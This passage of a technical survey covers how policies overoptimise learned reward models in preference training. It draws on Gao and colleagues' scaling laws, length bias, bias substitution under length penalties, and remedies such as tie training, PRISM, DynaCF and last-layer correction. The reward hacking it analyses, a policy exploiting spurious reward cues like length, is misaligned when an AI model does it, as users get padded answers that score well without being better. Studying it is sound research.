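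Worst-group accuracy is also unreliable when there are many small groups. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) predicted star ratings from reviews and treated each reviewer as a group. On Yelp reviews, the lowest accuracy for any reviewer was 34% in the validation set, which had 523 reviewers, and 18% in the test set, which had 522 different ones. Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile was much more stable, at 54% and 52%. They therefore recommend considering several of the worst groups together, with the most weight on the worst and less on each one after it.

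*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) protects against changes in group proportions and two other shifts. The prompts within each group may change, so the method trains on slightly altered numerical representations of them. The preferences may also change, so it assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels could be reversed. This assumption keeps the policy from becoming too confident, because the best score difference for a pair becomes $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, about 2.9 if $\rho$ is 5%, whereas the ordinary loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

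The groups in Jian and Yang's main experiment are six clusters of similar prompts and answers that an algorithm found, although they cite work on groups of people. The table shows how often the smaller of their two models, with half a billion parameters, ranked pairs correctly after the proportions of these clusters changed.

| | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| Protection against group changes only | 83.0% | 76.8% |
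| Protection against prompt changes only | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| All three protections | 84.6% | 81.7% |

Training on the worst group, the part closest to the method of Ramesh and colleagues, improved worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points in the situation it was designed for, while altering the prompts improved it by 4.3 points. With a one-billion-parameter model, training on the worst group made no real difference (83.4% with and without it).

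## When a policy is optimised against the reward model

A reward model's errors affect which answers it scores later, because training makes the policy produce high-scoring answers more often. If the reward model overrates long answers, most of the answers it scores will soon be long. By contrast, when a classifier labels photos from a camera trap at a new location, its errors don't affect which animals walk past.

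The shifted distribution $Q$ in the definition of a shortcut didn't depend on the rule under test, but during policy training it does. An error that almost never occurs in the training pairs can become common because it raises the score.

### Overoptimisation

Measuring the damage requires judging the true quality of many answers, which is expensive to do with people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human annotators. This "gold" model, with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as chosen. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies, with reinforcement learning or by keeping the best of $n$ samples, and recorded both the proxy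 score and the gold score.

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-$n$ selection, the divergence is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, so choosing from 1,000 samples gives 5.9. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

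$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \gamma \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\gamma)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

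One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, "A sponge" scored highest on a proxy with 12 million parameters, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the answer with the highest proxy score described a tornado. It had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, below the starting policy's average of zero.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\gamma$, so the gold score fell less under optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A six-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given divergence without raising the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early.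 Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average gold score is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

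If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. When the gold score does fall, Gao and colleagues expect the main cause to be proxies failing on answers unlike their training data. Their example is a proxy that learns that longer answers are better, because this was always true in its training data, and is then used on answers so long that it is no longer true. This is a shortcut in the sense used here, and they had seen policies write very long answers in other experiments.

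The gold model was itself trained on human choices. If it also overrated length, padding would have counted as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the gap between the proxy and the gold model, not the gap between the gold model and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score. The best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about equally well, so the evidence for the logarithm in particular is weak. Correcting for length during training didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

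Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. In their theory, every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality, so a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. The best of $N$ such answers is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average, and $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers. If 300 comparisons are relevant to a prompt, the data supports a divergence of at most $\log 601 \approx 6.4$, and doubling the data raises this limit by only about 0.7. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained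 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold score.

The theory contains no spurious features, so scarce data alone can limit what optimisation achieves. Shortcuts are an additional problem, and more data may not remove them.

### What the best policy does with a small cue

The earlier training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises movement away from the starting policy at a price $\beta$, has an exact solution. For each prompt, it equals

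$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first term doesn't depend on the policy and the second is never positive, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time. But with $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy produces that answer $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ times as often as the other.

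The effect on length follows in the same way. Let $\ell$ be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, and suppose that the starting policy's lengths are normally distributed. If length adds $0.1\,\ell$ to the score and is independent of everything else that affects it, the new distribution of lengths is proportional to

$$e^{-\ell^2/2}\; e^{0.1\,\ell/0.05} = e^{2}\, e^{-(\ell-2)^2/2}.$$

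This is a normal distribution with the same spread and a mean of 2. If answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, they now average 300, longer than 97.7% of the original answers.

The formula applies to every feature in the same way, so a core feature with ten times the weight would shift ten times as far if it had no limit. Many core features do have one. Suppose the starting policy answers correctly half the time and a correct answer earns one extra point. The table shows the best policy for different values of $\beta$.

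| Price of moving, $\beta$ | Correct answers | Shift in mean length (standard deviations) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 0 | 200 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.1 | 205 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.5 | 225 |
| 0.05 | almost 100% | 2 | 300 |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 5 | 450 |

By $\beta = 0.2$ the policy has almost nothing left to gain from correctness, and further optimisation does little except make its answers longer. Testing the reward model's accuracy on the starting policy's answers would not reveal this, because the model scores a wrong answer above a correct one only if the wrong one is more than 500 words longer, which would happen in fewer than one in a trillion random pairs.

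Two reward models can also rank every tested pair identically and still produce different policies. Suppose a second reward model adds 0.4 points per standard deviation of length instead of 0.1, and no two answers in the audit distribution differ by more than 100 words. Both models score correct answers above wrong ones and, when two answers are equally correct, score the longer one higher, so their accuracies are identical. With $\beta = 0.05$, a policy optimised against the first model writes answers averaging 300 words, while one optimised against the second averages 600.

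Even multiplying all the scores by 2 changes the best policy, because it has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt has no effect, as in the Bradley-Terry loss. Rescaling doesn't affect best-of-$n$ selection, which uses only the ranking of the samples. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, reinforcement-learning code often divides the scores in each batch by their standard deviation, which in effect multiplies $\beta$ by that standard deviation. The amount of optimisation can therefore change during training even if the developer keeps $\beta$ fixed.

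### Bias substitution

The example assumed that length was independent of the other features. When features are correlated, the best policy shifts their means by $\Sigma w/\beta$, where $w$ is the vector of the reward model's weights and $\Sigma$ now contains the covariances of the features among the starting policy's answers. Removing the weight on one feature therefore also changes the shifts in the features correlated with it.

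Suppose a reward model gives a weight of 0.1 to each of length, confident tone and accuracy, all measured in standard deviations. In the starting policy's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confident tone, because hedging adds words, and of 0.2 with accuracy. Confident tone and accuracy are uncorrelated. With $\beta = 0.05$, removing the weight on length has the following effect.

| Shift from the starting policy (standard deviations) | With the weight on length | Without it |
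|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The weight on confidence hasn't changed, but the reward for length had been limiting confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of result reward bias substitution, where a remedy for one bias moves the policy along another spurious feature without improving true quality.

They tested this by training a three-billion-parameter Llama model for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, against a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each setting four times.

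| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, questions with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, and any change in sycophancy wasn't statistically significant. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning in general.

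The cause of the accuracy loss is less certain. Lamparth and colleagues say that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, but expressed confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter responses may also leave the model less room to recall relevant facts before committing to an answer, which would lower accuracy without changing the tone. Adding a penalty on expressed confidence to the one on length would help show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

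### Why the audit can miss it

Lamparth and colleagues classify a remedy by its effect on the optimised policy. It succeeds if true quality rises and no other spurious feature changes. If quality rises but another feature also changes, the success is contaminated. If another feature changes and quality doesn't rise, the result is bias substitution. If quality falls and no other feature changes, the result is overcorrection. A remedy that changes neither quality nor any other spurious feature is a "silent non-op".

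They prove that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish the first four outcomes, even if the score uses the true quality of every audited answer. The proof uses a reward model that adds up three features with equal weights: length, a second spurious feature, and true quality. The remedy removes length from this sum. The three features are independent in the audit distribution. The proof considers four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table shows the results for $\beta = 1$.

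| Correlation of length with the other spurious feature | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other spurious feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit distribution, the reward model and the remedy are the same in every row, so any score computed from them is too. This is true however sophisticated the benchmark is, because it contains no information about the starting policy.

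The label in the third row is odd because the shift in the other spurious feature falls from 1.5 to 1.0, which means the policy exploits that feature less than before. The label still applies because the definition includes changes in either direction. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the shift would rise, so the theorem doesn't depend on this oddity.

The theorem depends on the audited answers coming from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If they come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for $\pi^*$, and estimate the outcome without training anything. Lamparth and colleagues accept this, but note that the estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy favours answers that the starting policy rarely writes. The theorem shows that identical scores can go with opposite outcomes,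 not that benchmark scores are usually uninformative. On that question, Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which training against the reward model with the highest score on the benchmark RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

The audit distribution can also affect the remedy. In another of their constructed examples, the reward model adds $\ell + \ell^2$ for length, so it favours longer answers around the average length but shorter ones among very short answers. A developer who audits answers of average length estimates a weight of 1.0 and subtracts it, which lowers true quality. A developer who audits answers 1.5 standard deviations below the average length estimates a weight of −1.4. Subtracting this negative weight adds a reward for length, which raises true quality.

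A second theorem shows that measuring the true quality and the other spurious features of the policy's answers, with and without the remedy, is enough to tell the outcomes apart. The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, but Lamparth and colleagues draw practical advice from it. They recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward model, by best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, and reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy. This test can't rule out substitution onto a feature that nobody measured, and it still requires some measure of true quality.

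They applied part of this test to a published method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools answers to different prompts, but only score differences between answers to the same prompt affect a policy. Within prompts, the four newer reward models had negative correlations after the correction, and three of these were stronger than before. When they used best-of-$n$ selection on school maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

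Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on reducing biases in preference learning. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of the five the evidence comes from new tests run for the survey. Another twelve measured the optimised policy and found an improvement, but didn't report whether other spurious features had changed. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on the policy's true quality. So none of the 30 reported enough to establish a clean success by this standard, though many of the methods may still have worked.

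### The same problem in image classifiers

Vision researchers had already seen remedies for one shortcut increase models' reliance on others. Zhiheng Li, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues (2023), whose finding is summarised in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, called this a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma". *MiMu* (2025) reports the reverse effect when a second cue is added. Image models relied heavily on backgrounds and less on watermarks, but they relied less on the background when the training pictures contained both cues than when the background was the only one.

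A classifier substitutes one cue for another when training adjusts its rule to the cues that remain. A reward model can do the same, as the earlier formula for a linear model shows. Suppose length and list formatting are the only features, each with a mean feature difference of 0.3 and a second moment of 1, and their cross moment is 0.5. Each gets a linearised weight of $2(0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.3)/(1 - 0.25) = 0.4$. If a developer hides length from the model and retrains it, the weight on formatting rises to $2 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, because formatting now also stands in for length.

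Lamparth and colleagues studied a remedy that subtracts the length term after training. This leaves the weight on formatting at 0.4, and only the policy changes. Inspecting the reward model's weights would therefore reveal substitution caused by retraining, but not the kind in their theorem. A developer who retrains the reward model and then optimises a policy against it could get both kinds of substitution.

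### Shortcuts or adversarial examples?

A reasonable objection is that these failures resemble adversarial examples more than shortcuts, because policy training searches for answers that one particular reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as very closely related to overoptimisation.

The answer about the tornado fits this description well. It was longer than "A sponge", but a rambling answer about mussels was more than twice as long and had a proxy score of only −0.19, so a preference for length can't explain the ranking. With enough samples, a search will find some answer that a weak reward model happens to overrate. The theory of Aouad and colleagues describes this kind of failure, since the theory includes no features that a reward model could misuse systematically.

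Unlike a search for errors of any kind, shortcut learning explains why policies so often end up with longer answers. The preference data contains the cue, so a researcher can predict the direction of the failure before optimising anything. In the Sudoku experiment, for instance, the mislabelled examples all ended in 7, and so did most of the grids the generator later produced.

The two explanations also predict different results from further tests. Reward models trained separately on the same pairs should share a shortcut but make different accidental errors, so averaging their scores should reduce the accidental errors and leave the shortcut in place. Training on more pairs from the same distribution should also reduce accidental errors, but it should not remove a weight on length that helps predict annotators' choices. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without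 eliminating it, as one would expect if both kinds of error contribute.

Which kind matters more probably depends on how hard the policy searches. The KL penalty offers limited protection against strange answers when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.05$, an answer that was originally a billion times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its score is only $0.05 \times \log 10^9 \approx 1.04$ points higher. But training can reinforce only answers that the policy samples, and the policy would hardly ever sample such an answer directly. It would need far more samples to reach one, or a series of small steps that each raised the score. Length varies in every batch, so the policy can start to exploit a preference for longer answers almost at once.

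## Remedies taken over from vision research

Researchers have mostly tried to remove the reward model's preference for cues such as length before training a policy against it. They change the training data, penalise dependence on the cue, give some pairs less weight, or correct the finished model. All four approaches have precedents in image classification. Comparison data can also include pairs in which neither answer is better, a kind of training example that class labels don't allow.

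### Changing the data

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in random styles but kept the labels, which broke the link between label and texture. A reward model developer could likewise rewrite answers at different lengths and keep the same winner. Ties between equally good answers of different lengths address the length cue more directly, because neither answer is better, so the correct score difference is zero. Hard class labels have no direct counterpart to a tie. The closest would be a picture of empty grass labelled "cow" half the time and "camel" the other half, but both labels would be wrong.

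A reward model can learn from a tie if each answer counts as half a winner. With a score difference of $d$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12 \log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12 \log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $d = 0$.

RRM, the 2025 method that separates prompt-dependent preferences from artefacts, makes such pairs from existing data by attaching the chosen and rejected answers from one prompt to a different prompt. For instance, it might put a long and a short answer about garlic under a question about planets. Neither answers the question, so RRM labels the pair a tie. It also adds pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt. In its own experiments, RRM raised a nine-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. A DPO policy trained with its help won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after adjustment for length, up from 33.5%.

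This method does not require anyone to specify the cue. The neutral pairs discourage any preference that does not depend on the prompt, which corresponds to the term $b(y)$ in the earlier split of the score. This includes preferences for length and emojis, but also for clear writing, which most people would want to reward. Agreement with the user depends on the prompt, so the neutral pairs give no direct protection against sycophancy. A reward model could also satisfy them by rewarding length only in on-topic answers.

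### Tie training

Moya and colleagues construct tied pairs of answers that match in their core features and differ in their spurious ones. They pick the winner of each pair at random and train with the ordinary loss. On average, this gives the same loss as a half-and-half label, so the training code doesn't have to change.

In their linear model, the random labels make the mean feature difference of the ties zero. The ties therefore don't pull the weights in any direction at the start of training, but they do add to the second moments of the spurious features. Let $\alpha$ be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture. The linearised optimum becomes

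$$\big[\alpha\,\Sigma + (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma_{\text{tie}}\big]\,\theta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_{\text{tie}}$ is zero except in the block for the spurious features. Ties thus act like a penalty on large weights that applies only to spurious features. If those features are uncorrelated with one another and each has a second moment of $\lambda_0$ in the ordinary pairs and $\sigma^2$ in the ties, then

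$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{s,\text{mix}}\rVert}{\lVert\theta_s\rVert} \le \frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}.$$

If there are as many ties as ordinary pairs and the second moments are equal, the spurious weights shrink by at least half. If the second moment is five times as large in the ties, the weights shrink to a sixth of their original size or less. Ties with a strong contrast in the cue therefore reduce the spurious weights more than ties with a weak contrast.

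The table shows the results of applying this to the earlier collection in which annotators liked longer answers and the longer answer won 65% of pairs. The answers in tied pairs differ in length as much as those in ordinary pairs.

| Share of ties | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Upper limit on length weight from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
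| 50% | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The weight on correctness rises towards 0.80, the value it would have if the model had no access to length. In the other collection, where annotators ignored length, the weight on length was already zero and tie training keeps it there. Tie training therefore avoids the error of group DRO, which made that weight negative.

Ties that vary only one cue can increase reliance on another. In the earlier example, length and list formatting were the only features, and each had a weight of 0.40. If half the pairs are ties that differ only in length, the weight on length falls to 0.17 and the weight on formatting rises to 0.51, because formatting partly substitutes for length. The formula's guarantee assumes ties that vary every spurious feature equally.

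If annotators value length and are right to, training on ties that differ in length removes a legitimate preference.

### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues first checked the formula on artificial data with five core and five spurious features, and the measured reduction matched it. They then trained small neural networks on inputs in which a random nonlinear function had mixed the core and spurious features. Ordinary training left a gap of about 70 percentage points between aligned and conflicting pairs. Ties reduced the gap to about 45 points and raised accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to 70%. Ties made little difference with small training sets, where most of the error came from having too few pairs.

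For the language model that chose between two hotels, the selected ties were pairs of hotels that had nearly equal utility but differed as much as possible in attributes such as building age and lobby size. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test pairs, on pairs with the spurious correlation suppressed, and on pairs with it reversed.

| | Same correlations | Suppressed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
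| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Training with ties removed most of the damage from reversed correlations without hurting performance on ordinary pairs. The model trained with ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was suppressed. A leftover preference for the spurious attributes would produce the opposite order, so the two test sets may also differ in difficulty.

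The result shows that good ties work, but not that developers can obtain them. The hotels came with a utility formula, so the researchers could compute which pairs were nearly equal and which attributes didn't affect utility. For real answers, Moya and colleagues suggest changing a known cue directly, varying several suspected cues while preserving the content, or combining prompts and answers as RRM does. They leave constructing ties automatically and testing on natural preference data to future work. DPO trains a policy, but the hotel accuracies measure only how it chose between two given hotels, not what it would write when answering freely.

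### Choosing the ties

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues examine which ties are worth training on. They build a pool of ties by pairing each chosen answer with a version whose spurious features they have changed. They then train a model on the ordinary pairs alone and compare its scores for the two versions.

Suppose the two versions differ in their spurious features by $d$ and in implicit reward by $m$. Averaged over both possible labels, the gradient of the tie's loss is

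$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right) d.$$

If the model already scores the two versions equally, the score difference $m$ is zero and training on the tie changes nothing. A tie with an $m$ of 2 has 7.6 times the effect of a tie with the same feature difference and an $m$ of 0.2.

Some ties increase overall reliance on spurious features, because when training lowers the weight on one such feature, the other weights adjust. Moya, Matlia and colleagues estimate each tie's net effect with an influence function, a standard approximation of how the trained model would change if one example counted slightly more in training. In their linear experiment, the predicted effects differed from the measured ones by 4.2% overall and had the right sign in 99.8% of cases.

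Influence takes a lot of computation for a language model. Ranking ties by the absolute value of $m$ takes less, because it requires only scoring the answers. Among rules that use only score differences, this one is provably the best on average and for small changes, if the ties' feature differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary pairs.

They tested the rules on one-billion-parameter language models, using a version of the hotel task and a a second task built from a public safety dataset. In the second task, the safe answer was always the preferred one. They inserted emojis so that safe answers usually had more of them than unsafe ones in training and fewer in the test.

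| Accuracy with reversed correlations | Hotels | Emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ties chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, while the emoji task required 500 selected ties to do so. The rule that needs little compute matched the influence estimate on hotels and beat it on emojis. The emoji task uses real answers, but the researchers planted the cue and could remove it perfectly.

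When ties are less reliable, selecting for large score differences could favor the false ones. Suppose a program shortens answers and sometimes deletes the sentence that made an answer correct. A good reward model will score the two versions very differently, so the rule will rank this false tie near the top. If 50 of 1,000 candidates are false in this way, a random 100 would include about five of them, while the 100 with the largest score differences might include all 50. Their random labels would then train the model to ignore correctness. *Selective Tie Learning* assumes a pool of sound ties and doesn't address how to build one.

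### Penalising dependence on the cue

Other methods change the training objective instead of the data. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) assume that training examples come from several environments, such as the locations of camera traps. They look for features on which the same final classifier works best in every environment. Grass would fail this test if the proportion of cows on grass varied between locations, whereas shape would pass. Nobody has to name the cue, but someone has to sort the examples into environments where the cue's usefulness varies.

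Later work on classifiers tried to infer the environments from the data. In *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to language models, using it to train the policy rather than the reward model. Their method automatically sorts the data into groups on which performance differs as much as possible, then trains the policy to do well on the harder groups and restrains it more on the easier ones. They report more stable training and better generalisation. However, consistent performance across groups does not protect against a reward model that overrates long answers in every group, because the policy can get high rewards in all of them by writing more.

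The PRISM method applies its penalties to the reward model and requires a list of cues. Ye and colleagues count an answer's characters and measure how varied its vocabulary is, and they have GPT-4o rate qualities such as sycophancy and creativity from 0 to 10. For each cue $j$, with measured value $\Phi_j$, they calculate how similar the two answers in a pair are and take a weighted average:

$$K = \sum_j a_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\Phi_j(y_c)-\Phi_j(y_r)\rVert^2}{\omega_j^2}\right)$$

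The weights $a_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ determines how large a difference has to be to matter. $K$ is 1 if the answers match on every cue and close to 0 if they differ a lot on all of them. The loss for a pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

where the correlations run over all the answers in a training batch.

Subtracting $\lambda_1 K$ means that a slightly larger score difference is required when the cues don't differ between the answers, so training puts more emphasis on those pairs. The effect is small because $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1. When the two answers have equal scores, a pair with $K = 1$ counts only 5% more than one with $K = 0$. $K$ also stays the same when the answers swap places, so it can't be used to distinguish aligned pairs from conflicting ones.

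The correlation penalty acts on the cue's direction, but it can overcorrect. In the earlier collections, the correct answer was the longer one in 75% of pairs, so even a perfect judge of correctness would give scores that correlate with length. Removing that correlation would require a length weight of minus half the correctness weight. Veitch and colleagues showed that the right independence condition depends on how the cue and the label came to be associated, but this penalty uses the same condition for every cue. The penalized cues include GPT-4o's rating of an answer's helpfulness, which most developers would count as a core feature.

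Ye and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on nearly 800,000 natural preference pairs from eight public collections. It scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for a model from RLHFlow, the project that had assembled the training data. On RM-Bench, it averaged 71.0%, the highest of the thirteen models they compared, followed by a Skywork model at 70.1%.

On the hard comparisons, however, in which style favours the wrong answer, the PRISM method scored 46.9%, barely above the 46.6% of the runner-up, the Skywork model. Five other models scored higher, up to 53.0%, which puts the PRISM method sixth by worst-group accuracy. Its gains were larger on the easy and normal comparisons, at 1.6 points each, so it seems to have become better at judging content without relying less on style. The models also had different training data, and an ordinary model trained on the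 same pairs would have been a better control.

Even the lead on the average is uncertain, because the table's figures for the PRISM method are inconsistent. Its three difficulty levels average 71.3% and its four subjects average 73.1%, but the reported average is 71.0%. In the other rows, the mean of the levels agrees with the mean of the subjects.

Ye and colleagues also report that the model's scores on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. That is compatible with the poor score on hard comparisons if the correlations pool answers to different prompts. A model can consistently give the more elaborate of two answers to the same prompt a higher score, but the correlation will be weak if scores vary much more between prompts for other reasons. They also used the reward model to choose the best of eight answers and to label pairs for DPO. Both policies had higher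 win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than those using an ordinary reward model, RRM or ODIN.

### Reweighting examples

Group DRO needs group labels in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid this requirement in *Just Train Twice*. They train a first classifier briefly, then train a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. A classifier that has learned "grass, therefore cow" will misclassify cows on beaches, so its mistakes serve as a substitute for group labels. The method still uses group labels on a validation set to choose hyperparameters.

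The same procedure is risky with human choices. In the earlier collection of 1,000 pairs where annotators ignored length, a first reward model that always preferred the longer answer would get the 400 pairs wrong where annotators chose the shorter one. Annotators had picked the wrong answer in 225 of those, so most of the extra weight would go to mistaken labels. If the first model judged correctness perfectly, it would disagree with the annotators only on the 300 mislabeled pairs, and all the extra weight would go to them.

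DynaCF instead reduces the weight of pairs whose score difference depends heavily on surface features. Liu, Miao and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Before training, a program makes edited versions of each chosen answer with simpler formatting, fewer filler words or a more neutral tone. It discards edits that change too much, such as the numbers in a maths solution.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions against the same rejected answer.
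3. The pair's sensitivity $s$ is the average absolute change in the score difference, plus a penalty for each edited version that scores below the rejected answer.
4. The pair's ordinary loss is multiplied by $\max(0.1,\; 1-s)$.

In the planets example, the Jupiter answer scored 2.0 and the Saturn answer 0.5. If removing the bold type lowers the Jupiter answer's score to 1.6, the score difference falls from 1.5 to 1.1 and the pair gets a weight of 0.6. If removing it lowers the score to 0.3, below the Saturn answer's score, the pair gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

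Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a natural preference dataset, and tested them on RM-Bench.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four billion parameters, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Four billion parameters, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Eight billion parameters, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Eight billion parameters, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

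Unlike PRISM, DynaCF made its largest gains on the hard comparisons. The control models had the same starting point and training data. The four-billion-parameter model still does no better than guessing on the hard comparisons.

The sensitivity has to come from the current model. When the researchers calculated it only once, before training, the hard score fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. Recalculating it more often steadily improved the result. They explain that until a model has learned its preferences, it can't be used to identify which pairs will encourage a shortcut.

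The formula has two weaknesses. The sensitivity depends on the scale of the scores, so if all scores double, the first pair's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.2 even though the model relies on bold type no more than before. The penalty in step 3 applies whenever the edited answer scores below the rejected one, even if the original already did. A conflicting pair that the model gets wrong because of its shortcut therefore loses weight, although it could help correct the shortcut and *Just Train Twice* would give it more weight.

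DynaCF doesn't need a label for the cue in each pair, but someone has to write rules for the surface features to edit. The main experiments test only the reward models, so they don't show whether a policy trained against one would behave better.

### Correcting a trained model

A classifier that relies on backgrounds may still represent the animal's shape. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) use this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They train a network normally, freeze everything except the last layer, and retrain that layer on a small set of pictures in which the groups are balanced. The network keeps its features and learns new weights for them. Only this small set needs group labels.

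Mechanistic reward shaping, by Fein and colleagues, also works on what a finished reward model has learned. It takes the list of numbers $h$ that the model computes just before its score, and finds a direction in it that represents the cue. For length, the researchers averaged $h$ over long correct solutions to school maths problems and over concise correct solutions to the same problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the probe $p$. They then remove that direction from every answer:

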